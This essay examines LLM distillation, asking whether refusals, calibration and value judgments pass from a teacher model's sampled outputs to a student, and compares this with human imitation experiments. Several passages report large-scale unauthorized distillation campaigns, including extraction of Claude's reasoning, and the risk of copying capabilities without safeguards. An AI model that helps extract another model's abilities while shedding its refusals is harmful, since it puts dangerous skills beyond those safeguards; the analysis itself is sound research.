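# Which properties of a trained model survive learning only from its sampled outputs

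## Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner recounted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The original aim was to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one. With language models, distillation now often means that a developer prompts the teacher, collects its written answers and trains the student on them, without using the teacher's internals.

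Developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs because this passes on the teacher's abilities. The teacher also has other properties, such as which requests it declines, how sure it sounds of its claims, and how much weight it gives to different considerations. Whether the student acquires these from the teacher's text alone depends on the property.

### From probabilities to training text

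A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.07 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.03 to all other tokens combined. To write, the model samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and an answer containing "Canberra" doesn't show that "Sydney" had a probability of 0.07. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. Temperatures below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

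The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training sets the weights using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an answer. Every training step shifts the weights a little to make the answer's tokens more probable given the tokens before them.

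Output-only distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a teacher model. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research ran a typical case in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which outsiders can use but not inspect, and the students were small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

The first step is choosing prompts. Chi and colleagues took 200,000 from a cleaned collection of real chatbot conversations. The choice matters because a habit of the teacher will not appear openly in the data unless a prompt elicits it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that a developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

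The next step is to sample the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues collected one answer per prompt and limited responses to 1,536 tokens. Sampling once per prompt takes little compute, but it captures only one of the many answers the teacher might have written.

The developer then filters the teacher's outputs, commonly to remove duplicates, errors and low-quality text, and often uses a model to find them. The developer can also delete whatever the student should not learn, such as every answer in which the teacher declined to help.

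Last, the student trains on the remaining examples. In the Microsoft experiment, it made three passes through them in batches of 256, or about 2,400 weight updates.

### What each method lets the student see

The older form of the technique gives the student much more. In logit distillation the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out the difference as one between two training losses. Write *c* for the text so far, *q* for the teacher's probabilities, *π* for the student's, and *y* for the token that the teacher happened to write. Training pushes down one of these quantities:

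$$\ell_{\text{logit}} = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{text}} = -\log \pi(y \mid c)$$

The sum on the left runs over the whole vocabulary and is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the Australian example, it pulls the student towards 0.90 for "Canberra" and 0.07 for "Sydney". The loss on the right involves only one token. If the teacher produced "Canberra", that single example pulls the student towards giving "Canberra" a probability of 1, and the teacher's 0.07 for "Sydney" is lost.

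Both methods usually train the student on text that it did not write, so the student may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes an error in the third line of a mathematical solution, a teacher's solution without that error doesn't show how to continue from there. Song and Zheng cite an older result from robotics and control that, under certain assumptions, a small imitation error *ε* at each step can grow to a total error of order *εT²* over *T* steps, because each mistake takes the learner further from the situations it trained on.

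In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes versions that use the teacher's probability for only the token the student sampled, for a subset of candidate tokens, or for the entire vocabulary. Even the single-token version gives the student a teacher probability, which sampled text alone does not include.

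| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student gets at each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output-only distillation | The teacher | The token the teacher wrote |
| Logit distillation | The teacher, or an existing source | The teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probability for the student's token, for a subset of tokens, or for all of them |

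Some methods don't fit neatly into the table. Chi and colleagues also trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and then rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator rated highly. The student learns from its own writing, but the teacher still contributes only text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same restriction, with the teacher's token probabilities, hidden states and weights all unavailable. Because everything the discriminator can learn about the teacher comes from sampled answers, such methods count as output-only distillation when asking what samples can transmit.

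Training with a discriminator can make better use of the teacher's samples than plain fine-tuning. On a test of 500 chat prompts graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the largest student (Qwen2.5-14B) scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 52.1 with the discriminator. The teacher scored 51.7. The plainly fine-tuned student scored lower than the discriminator-trained student even though it shared more short word sequences with the teacher. So a student can pick up more of a teacher's phrasing but less of the quality of its answers.

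### Who distills whom

All of these methods are available inside a laboratory, where distillation is routine. Google distills its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Makers of open models also distill; CNAS cites the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 as an example.

An outside distiller normally has only a model's text. In July 2026, Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* reported no evidence that outside distillers were getting token-level probabilities or full hidden reasoning. The claim about reasoning is now out of date. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* described several companies extracting the step-by-step reasoning that its Claude models produce before answering. This reasoning is still sampled text, so these campaigns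 also count as output-only distillation.

Much of this training happens without the permission of the teacher model's owner. In April 2026, Toner told the US Senate about three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they tried to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges across some 24,000 accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI put the entire supervised fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1 model at 6.4 billion tokens.

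Later counts are far higher. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Adding its counts for four other companies brings the total to about 190 million. In October, the company reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new defences had cut the data harvested by roughly 90 to 99 percent.

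Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gain from distillation. Toner thought it was unlikely to be the main reason they keep pace, and stressed that it cannot copy a model in full. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), call it the core of those companies' development strategy. Sokhansanj's best argument for doubting that they gain much was that DeepSeek had one of China's strongest models but accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges in the February disclosure. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

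The other properties a student model picks up from its teacher may matter to the public as much as the capabilities it gains. A student that learned a strong teacher's skill at chemistry or hacking, but not its habit of declining dangerous requests, could help with requests the teacher would decline. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards in its models do not transfer to students.

### Refusals, calibration and value judgments

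The three properties differ in kind, and a single invented answer can show how. A tenant writes to a chatbot that the landlord has kept the deposit, and asks how to recover it and how to get into the landlord's email to prove that he lied. The model replies:

> I can't help you get into his email. On the deposit, I'm about 80% sure he had 30 days to return it or list his deductions, and I'd start with a letter telling him that. If he then offers you most of the money, I'd take it, because a court case could mean months of worry over a small sum.

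The opening sentence is a refusal. Anyone can see it in the text, and a researcher can count such sentences across thousands of answers. A model's refusal behavior includes both its wording and its rule for when to decline. One answer shows the full wording but reveals less about the rule, because the model may refuse all requests to break into accounts or only those that target a named person. Giving the model requests that range from harmless to dangerous shows where it starts to refuse.

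The "80% sure" bears on calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

We can tell whether the model meets this standard only by checking many such claims against the facts. Calibration is a relation between the confidence a model states and how often it is right, and a student can copy the stated confidence while being right less often. Suppose the teacher attaches "80% sure" to 100 claims about tenancy law and 80 of them are correct. A student that copies the phrase but gets only 60 such claims right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A model's confidence is also present in its token probabilities, as in the Canberra and Sydney example, and a student trained only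 on outputs doesn't receive those.

The advice to settle with the landlord is a value-laden judgment, meaning a choice that depends on what the chooser gives weight to. Here the model ranked peace of mind above a small sum of money. The text shows only one application of the rule behind that choice. The model may weigh time and stress against money and have found the sum too small, or it may recommend compromise in every quarrel. Both rules produce the same sentence here, but they would lead to different advice in other cases, such as if the landlord had kept a year's rent or had cheated ten earlier tenants. A student model trained on the answer could learn either rule, or neither, and still reproduce the sentence.

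### A test for inheritance

Showing that a student inherited a property requires comparing it with the base student, which is the same model before any training on the teacher's outputs. The base student already has refusals, confidence and preferences of its own, so finding a property in both the teacher and the trained student does not show that the student inherited it.

In a hypothetical case, a teacher model shows some trait in 90% of its answers. The student shows it in 25% of answers before training on the teacher's outputs and in 30% afterward. The student therefore inherited at most 5 of the 65 percentage points that originally separated it from the teacher. Comparing only the final rates, 30% and 90%, would wrongly suggest that it inherited a third of the trait.

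The 5 points are an upper limit because fine-tuning can change a model whatever the source of the examples. Many teachers write long, polite, well-organised answers, and training on these may raise the trait a little. This can be checked by training another copy of the base student on a second teacher's answers, with the same prompts, filters and amount of data. If that copy shows the trait in 29% of its answers, only 1 of the 5 points is specific to the first teacher. A property counts as inherited when the student differs in it from both the base student and a copy trained on another teacher's answers. The smaller of those two differences is the most that can be claimed as inherited.

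This standard is strict and can undercount effects. If training on any teacher's text tends to reduce the trait, a teacher that keeps it steady in the student has had an effect, but it won't show up in a comparison with the base student. Small samples can also hide an effect. With 100 test questions per model, the standard error on the difference between 30% and 25% is about 6 points, which is larger than the difference. With 1,000 questions, it is about 2 points.

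In the Microsoft experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.7 on the chat test before distillation and 49.2 after plain fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers, a gain of half a point. The final score was 95% of the teacher's 51.7, but it mostly reflects what the student could already do. On Dolly, a set of prompts from a different source, the student's score fell from 47.6 to 47.2. The experiments used only one teacher, so they don't show whether another strong model's answers would have had the same effect.

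Nobody outside the companies can run even the first comparison on the large commercial models in the news. CNAS notes that it would require training the same baseline model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need inputs that analysts cannot obtain. Controlled evidence therefore has to come mostly from smaller open models, which researchers can afford to train several times with different teachers.

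## What people copy when they learn by watching

A student model trained only on outputs learns from what its teacher wrote, without access to how the teacher produced it. People often learn under a similar restriction, from a finished tool or from a few minutes of watching someone work. Psychologists and anthropologists have tested what learners pick up this way. Some of their experiments include a control group that attempts the task without seeing anyone else's work, which serves the same purpose as the base student. Even before looking at evidence from models, these results give grounds for predicting which properties a student model will acquire.

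In this research, the demonstrator is the person whose work the learner sees, and teaching means active help, such as spoken advice. A teacher model in output-only distillation gives no such help, so by these definitions it is only a demonstrator.

### Imitation and emulation

A learner who imitates copies the demonstrator's actions, while one who emulates copies only the result and achieves it by other means. Suppose a man opens a stuck jar by tapping the lid twice, holding it under hot water and twisting. An imitator would repeat those steps, while an emulator might use a rubber glove to open the jar.

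Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested what leads a learner to imitate or emulate a demonstrator. They built two puzzle boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. Each box had a hole in the top, closed by a bolt, and a hole in the front, closed by a door, with a food reward in a tube behind it. The demonstrator hit the bolt three times, removed it and pushed a metal tool into the top hole. This had no effect because a barrier kept the tool away from the food. The demonstrator then opened the door and pulled the reward out. An observer could see the tool strike the barrier in the transparent box but not in the opaque one.

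The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and a group of children aged three and four. Each chimpanzee watched three demonstrations before its first attempt and one more before each of the next two, and later repeated the procedure with the other box. With the opaque box, the chimpanzees pushed the tool into both holes. With the transparent box, they tended to skip the top hole and go straight for the food. The children performed the useless steps with both boxes. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) similarly reports that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while children often reproduced actions.

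Researchers call copying useless steps overimitation. Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017) write in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* that children do it by the end of their second year and that adults do it too. Some researchers think the habit is useful because people must learn many skills whose steps make no obvious sense to a beginner.

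The chimpanzees' behaviour is harder to interpret because, as Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012) argue in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, puzzle boxes often call for actions that the animals already know. A chimpanzee that already knows how to poke with a stick could learn only where to use it. When the researchers had a trained chimpanzee demonstrate arbitrary actions for food, only one observer copied a familiar action, and none copied a new one.

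The children faithfully copied a step without learning that it did nothing, even when its lack of effect was visible. In distillation too, faithful copying is therefore weak evidence that the learner understands what the demonstrator was doing.

### Learning from the finished object

People can learn from a finished object without watching someone make it. In *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2009) asked 700 people in 70 small groups to make paper aeroplanes that flew as far as possible. Newcomers replaced earlier members one at a time. Depending on the group, they could watch others fold, inspect finished planes or receive teaching. Any one of these was enough for the planes to improve.

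Paper planes are an easy test of emulation, though. Tennie and colleagues point out that the participants had probably learned to make them long before, so seeing one may just have reminded them how. People can also work out how a finished plane was made by unfolding it or following the creases. Researchers call a task transparent if the result reveals how to produce it and opaque if it doesn't.

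*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) used a less familiar task. Participants had five minutes to make a basket out of 13 materials, including string, newspaper, drinking straws and a stapler, and then carried as much rice in it as they dared over five metres. Of the 190 participants, 180 worked in chains of six, in which each person learned from those before them. The other ten worked alone and made six baskets each.

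| Condition | What a builder could learn from | Groups whose last basket carried more than the first | Later baskets that broke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | Their own earlier baskets | 10 of 10 | 15 of 50 |
| Emulation | Finished baskets and the weight each had carried | 8 of 10 | 14 of 50 |
| Imitation | Watching earlier members build | 8 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| Teaching | Spoken advice from earlier members | 7 of 10 | 1 of 50 |

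Baskets carried more rice over the generations in all four conditions, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Zwirner and Thornton conclude that emulation is enough for a technology to improve. With only ten groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for teaching, and six of the ten best final baskets came from teaching chains.

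A bigger problem for studying transmission is that people working alone also improved. So we can't tell from a better basket at the end of a chain how much its maker learned from earlier members. The same caution applies to a student model whose scores rise after distillation.

How people learned did affect how often their baskets broke. Builders who received advice broke one of their 50 baskets, while at least ten broke in every other condition. Zwirner and Thornton suggest that advisers could describe weaknesses they had discovered while carrying rice. Such weaknesses, such as a handle about to break, aren't visible when a basket is standing on a table.

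Emulators also copied less closely, changing more of the materials from one basket to the next than people in the other conditions did. Builders who knew how the previous basket had performed made more changes if it had carried little, so they were deciding what was worth copying. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* suggests in its title that learning from other people's failures in this way may not matter much in general.

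People could improve their baskets alone, so a stricter test needs a design that learners wouldn't invent unaided. Reindl and colleagues asked 73 children aged four to six to build something as tall as possible from sticks and modelling clay. Some watched an experimenter build a 46 cm tower on a three-legged base, some saw only the finished tower, and some saw nothing. None of the children who saw nothing built a tripod. Three of the 23 who watched the construction copied the tower, as did one of the 27 who saw only the result. Another child in the group that saw only the finished tower built a version with an extra stick on top, and five children across the two groups built smaller tripods.

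So a finished object can pass on a new design, but only a few children picked up the design that made height possible. Most picked up the more general idea of building higher. Children who saw a tower built their own to an average height of about 28 cm, whether or not they had watched its construction, while children who saw no tower averaged 18 cm. On a seven-point scale of resemblance to the model, raters gave the towers in both demonstration groups an average of 3.05, compared with 2.12 for children who saw no tower.

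### Tasks that hide how the work was done

Emulation does worse in opaque tasks. Zwirner and Thornton describe an earlier experiment in which people built weight-bearing devices from clay and reeds. The devices improved along chains whose members could watch each other build, but not along chains whose members saw only finished devices. The emulators also had no information about how well the earlier devices had worked, so they may have failed because they didn't know what to copy. In a computer task about designing fishing nets, people who saw the process beat those working alone, while people who saw only the finished nets did not.

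Watching isn't enough to learn some tasks. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 184 adults tried to learn to strike sharp flakes from flint, a technique that human ancestors used 2.5 million years ago. A trained experimenter started each chain of learners, and each learner had five minutes to learn. Morgan and colleagues weighed, measured and graded more than 6,000 pieces of flint. The table gives their estimates for the first learner in a chain, who learned directly from the experimenter.

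| Condition | Usable flakes per 100 hits | Share of flakes that were usable | Total quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working backwards from finished flakes | 3 | 55% | 13.0 |
| Watching | 4 | 58% | 15.7 |
| Basic teaching | 6 | 72% | 15.4 |
| Teaching with gestures | 7 | 72% | 19.8 |
| Teaching with speech | 10 | 73% | 23.6 |

When learning to make stone tools, people who watched an expert did hardly better than people who had only the finished flakes to learn from. Spoken teaching at least tripled the chance that a blow would produce a usable flake. Success depends on details a novice wouldn't know to look for, such as the angle of the edge and the ridges in the stone that carry the force, so a learner can see every blow without understanding why the expert aimed there.

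Even the benefits of teaching disappeared quickly. By the fifth person in a chain, performance was similar in all conditions and close to what people manage by intuition. In the chains with speech, knowledge about angles and ridges was soon lost, while correct advice about the edge of the striking surface lasted longer.

These numbers are uncertain because *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* counts only six to eight cases per condition in which a trained tutor taught a learner, and the estimates for watching and for working backwards overlap heavily. Five minutes is also very short for a craft that can take years to learn. Morgan and colleagues accept that watching might help more over a longer period, though they expect teaching to remain more effective.

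### Faster wheels and partial theories

The flint experiment measured only what people could do. A 2019 experiment in Lille, France, was designed to measure participants' understanding as well. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight on each of its four spokes towards the hub or the rim. Weights close to the hub give the wheel a low moment of inertia, so it is easier to spin up. Placing the weights unevenly shifts the centre of mass away from the hub, which can give the wheel a faster start.

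Students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. All but the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

In the 14 chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the average speed of a participant's last wheel rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, against a maximum of roughly 154. Average scores on the test barely changed, going from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5. People seemed able to inherit and improve a good design without knowing why it worked.

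In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without written theories. Only 6 of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly tried balanced wheels. They did better than others on questions about inertia but worse on questions about the centre of mass, because the partial theory had narrowed what they tried and so what they could find out.

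Critics of the experiment have focused on the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a member of a Lyon team that repeated the study, notes that participants could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. A participant who expected the three possible answers to be equally common would lose about a third of the marks. The Lyon team wrote new tests without this option and found that understanding did increase along with speed.

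In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, also without the misleading option. Speeds rose again, but test scores rose only slightly and had no relation to speed. They also graded the participants' written theories from 0 to 4. These grades improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. They argue that the test results differed because the test measured the wrong skill. Participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare wheels that somebody else had designed.

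This is a good objection to the claim that understanding stood still, but it doesn't establish that settings and speeds alone pass on understanding. Everyone in Gothenburg except the first in each chain also inherited a written theory, and they could learn from their own five attempts at the wheel. I think the three experiments together show that a learner can inherit a good result without fully understanding why it works, and that practice and explanation can fill in some of what is missing.

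### Copied or rebuilt

Learners who lack the full method have to supply part of it themselves, and anthropologists disagree about how much of culture works this way. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, set out the two positions. On the standard view, associated with Boyd and Richerson, people copy fairly faithfully and choose between the available versions. For example, parents usually give a baby an existing name without changing it, so names become common or rare because of which ones parents choose.

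Dan Sperber, Claidière, Morin and others think such cases are unusual and that people mostly rebuild what they learn. Nobody retells *Cinderella* word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother survive because they are easy to remember and storytellers tend to arrive at them again. Sperber calls such stable points attractors. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* applies a similar idea to tools, proposing that people use their understanding of physical objects to rebuild a technique and converge on good solutions.

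Acerbi and Mesoudi see copying and rebuilding as the ends of a continuum. A simple formula can express it. Let *x* be the demonstrator's version of some measurable trait, *a* the version the learner tends towards anyway, and *x′* the version the learner ends up with:

$$x' = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda a + \text{random error}$$

The learner copies the demonstrator, apart from random error, if *λ* is 0, and rebuilds the trait with no influence from the demonstrator if *λ* is 1. In the earlier hypothetical case, where the teacher showed a trait in 90% of answers and the student went from 25% to 30%, *λ* is at least 0.92.

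Chains of learners can help tell the two processes apart. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on pure copying error. People can't see differences in size below about 3%, so someone trying to copy a hand-axe exactly will still make it slightly too large or too small. If the errors are spread evenly between −3% and +3%, the average size stays the same, but the standard deviation between chains after *n* copies is about 0.03√(*n*/3), which is 5% after ten copies. When participants resized images of hand-axes, the chains drifted apart at close to this rate. When people made clay figurines by hand, the error was about 8% for experts and 15% for novices.

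Rebuilding has the opposite effect, because it pulls different chains towards the same place. With a *λ* of 0.2, each learner keeps 80% of the distance between *x* and *a*, so after ten steps 11% of the original distance is left. The flint chains fit this pattern, since they started from different kinds of teaching and ended at the same low level.

When what the learner observes (*x*) is close to what it would produce anyway (*a*), copying and rebuilding give the same outcome. A story can stay stable for centuries because each storyteller would have told it that way anyway. With models, comparing the trained student with the base student guards against mistaking this kind of similarity for inheritance from the teacher.

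The dispute is partly about definitions. Claidière and colleagues define attraction so broadly that it includes perfect copying, and Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that it then covers any directional change. Under Acerbi and Mesoudi's narrower definition, whether people copy or reconstruct is an empirical question, and the answer varies by subject and level of detail. People may preserve the plot of *Cinderella* while changing the wording every time they tell it. A model that learns from another model's outputs might copy the wording of its refusals but reconstruct the rule for when to refuse.

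Acerbi and Mesoudi also distinguish choosing between versions from changing them. Choosing requires more than one version, but changing can happen with only one. In distillation, the developer chooses by filtering the teacher's answers, and the student makes changes as it learns from the answers that remain.

### Predictions for student models

The value of *λ* should depend on how many relevant examples a learner sees. If an idealised learner gives its own prior tendency the weight of *k* observations and then sees *n* relevant examples, its *λ* is *k*/(*k* + *n*). With a *k* of 20, a learner that initially refuses 10% of some kind of request, and whose teacher refuses 90%, would refuse 83% after 200 examples. After five, it would refuse 26%. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but together with the human experiments it suggests that a model will keep more of its initial tendency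 when it sees fewer relevant examples.

A student model should copy its teacher's frequent, visible forms well, such as stock refusal sentences, typical answer length and favourite phrases. Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006), in *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains by chimpanzees and children*, found that even chimpanzees can pass on a visible technique faithfully. People also copy actions that serve no purpose, which is called overimitation, and this suggests that the student will pick up purposeless mannerisms too.

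A student that sees a rule applied but never explained should learn to apply it within the range of cases it has seen. People who tried only balanced wheels learned little about unbalanced ones. Likewise, a student that has seen advice only on small tenancy disputes may be unpredictable in a large one, such as when a landlord keeps a year's rent. Explanations might extend the range, since *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique works can adapt it to new situations.

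A student model should copy a behaviour poorly if its training prompts rarely call for it. A basket's weakness appears only under load, and baskets broke more often when their builders had no advice from experienced carriers. Similarly, a student trained on recipes and spreadsheet questions would see few responses to dangerous requests, however large its training set.

Expressed uncertainty should fade. A finished basket or wheel setting shows its maker's final choice but not the alternatives that came close, and a person retelling a claim can drop the "probably" and keep the rest. This prediction has the least support, because none of the experiments above measured how doubt passes from one person to another. It is also in tension with the expectation that frequent forms copy well, because a phrase such as "I'm about 80% sure" may be frequent. In that case, the wording could survive without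 the calibration.

Finally, the student should fill gaps from its prior, meaning whatever it tended to do before seeing the teacher's text. People with little usable information about flint fell back on intuition. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues describe chains in which random material gradually takes on patterns that human minds favour. Two students that start from different base models and train on the same answers should therefore differ most on questions those answers don't cover.

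### Where the comparison may fail

Some evidence suggests that models resemble people in what they pass on. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues report that language models summarising stories favour many of the same kinds of content as human participants, such as negative and social information. But summarising a story is different from training on one, and several features of training have no close human parallel.

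The chimpanzees could ignore the top of the transparent box because they wanted food. A student model doesn't pick out a goal in this way. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss counts every token of the answer, from the main point to a polite opening. This makes the student more like the overimitating children, so it is more likely to copy visible forms well and less likely to lose the teacher's uncertainty. A person can forget a "probably", but training pushes the student to reproduce it wherever the teacher wrote it.

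The student also doesn't find out what works. Emulators in the basket experiment knew how much rice each basket had carried, and every participant in Lille could test five wheels. In plain output-only distillation, the student gets neither kind of information. It adjusts to wrong answers just as it does to right ones, unless the developer has filtered out the wrong ones. On-policy distillation is closer to human teaching because the teacher scores the student's own attempts, but those scores are probabilities, which a student trained only on outputs never receives.

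Actions and results are also harder to tell apart in text. Each token is a visible step in writing an answer, so a student that reproduces the tokens is imitating. But the computation that selected each token is hidden, so the student has to build its own. Training on final answers alone is most like inspecting a finished basket, while training on written reasoning is more like watching someone make it. The flint experiment suggests that even a full view of the steps can leave out what guides them.

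The amount of data also differs. A person in a chain saw a few baskets or watched for five minutes, while the student in Chi and colleagues' experiment went through 200,000 answers three times. A behaviour that appears in one answer out of 10,000 would still supply 20 different examples, so rare behaviour may copy better in models than the human evidence suggests. But more data helps only if it includes the relevant situations. If no prompt raises a subject, the student gets no examples of how the teacher responds to it.

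The last and perhaps most important difference is that a student model can start from the same weights as its teacher, while no human learner begins as a copy of the demonstrator. This happens when a developer makes both models by fine-tuning one original. In that case, a training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's text might also make the student more like the teacher in ways unrelated to the text's content. We can't estimate the size of that effect from the human experiments, because their learners had to rely on what they could see or hear.

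## What a set of samples reveals about the teacher

The experiments with people suggest what a student model is likely to pick up. For models, we can also calculate what a student can learn from a set of samples, because the training loss is a known formula. The calculation applies to anything visible in the teacher's text, including its wording, how often it refuses, and how sure it sounds.

### What the training loss measures

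Suppose a developer draws each prompt *x* from some collection. The teacher answers with a text *y*, which it writes with probability *q*(*y* | *x*), and the student would have written the same text with probability *π*(*y* | *x*). The student's loss on this example is −log *π*(*y* | *x*), which is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens. The average loss over many examples splits into two parts:

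$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,H\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

To get from left to right, write −log *π* as −log *q* + log(*q*/*π*) and average the two terms separately. The first gives the teacher's entropy, *H*, a measure of how varied its answers are. The second gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

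$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does, and positive otherwise. Training the student can't change the teacher's entropy, so the average loss falls only if the student's probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

In the Canberra example, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.07 to "Sydney" and 0.03 to everything else, which the table lists as a single option.

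| Student | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Other | Average loss | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the teacher | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.386 | 0 |
| Less sure than the teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.613 | 0.227 |
| Surer than the teacher | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.093 |

Training on a single sampled "Canberra" pushes the student towards certainty in that answer. Over many samples of the same prompt, the occasional "Sydney" pushes it back, and the average loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that minimising the logit distillation loss is also equivalent to minimising the divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions. Both methods therefore have the same target, but they need different amounts of data to reach it.

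A capable enough student with unlimited samples can therefore learn everything the teacher does on those prompts. If the teacher refuses 12% of some kind of request, the student will too. This requires *q* to describe the text in the training set. Filtering the answers or changing the sampling temperature, which can distort confidence, gives the student a different target from the teacher's own probabilities.

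The assumption that the student is capable enough is harder to meet when the teacher is strong. Busbridge and colleagues ran logit distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The divergence between teacher and student grew as the teachers became more capable, and past a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. Those students had the teacher's full probabilities, so more samples would not have solved the problem.

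If a student can't match everything the teacher does, training puts little pressure on it to match rare behaviour, because the divergence weights each answer by how often the teacher gives it. If the teacher does something in one answer out of 10,000 and the student does it in one out of a million, that hundredfold error adds only about 0.0004 to the loss. By comparison, the student in the table that gave Canberra a lower probability had a loss of 0.227.

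### Prompts outside the training set

The average in the formula covers only the prompts the developer used, so the student's responses to other prompts don't affect the loss.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, make this precise for a simplified learner that treats every prompt separately. Let *N*(*x*) be the number of times prompt *x* appears in the data, and *N*(*x*, *y*) the number of times the teacher answered it with *y*. The student with the lowest possible loss is

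$$\hat{\pi}(y\mid x) = \begin{cases} N(x,y)\,/\,N(x) & \text{if } N(x) > 0 \\ \text{any probabilities at all} & \text{if } N(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

This student copies the frequencies in the data on prompts it has seen, but any behaviour on other prompts fits the data equally well.

The formula also shows a problem with collecting one answer per prompt, as Chi and colleagues did. *N*(*x*) is then 1, so the best-fitting student always gives the recorded answer. Real students mostly avoid this because they make only a few passes through the data and use the same weights for all prompts. They can then learn a frequency from thousands of single answers to similar questions, even though no one prompt reveals it.

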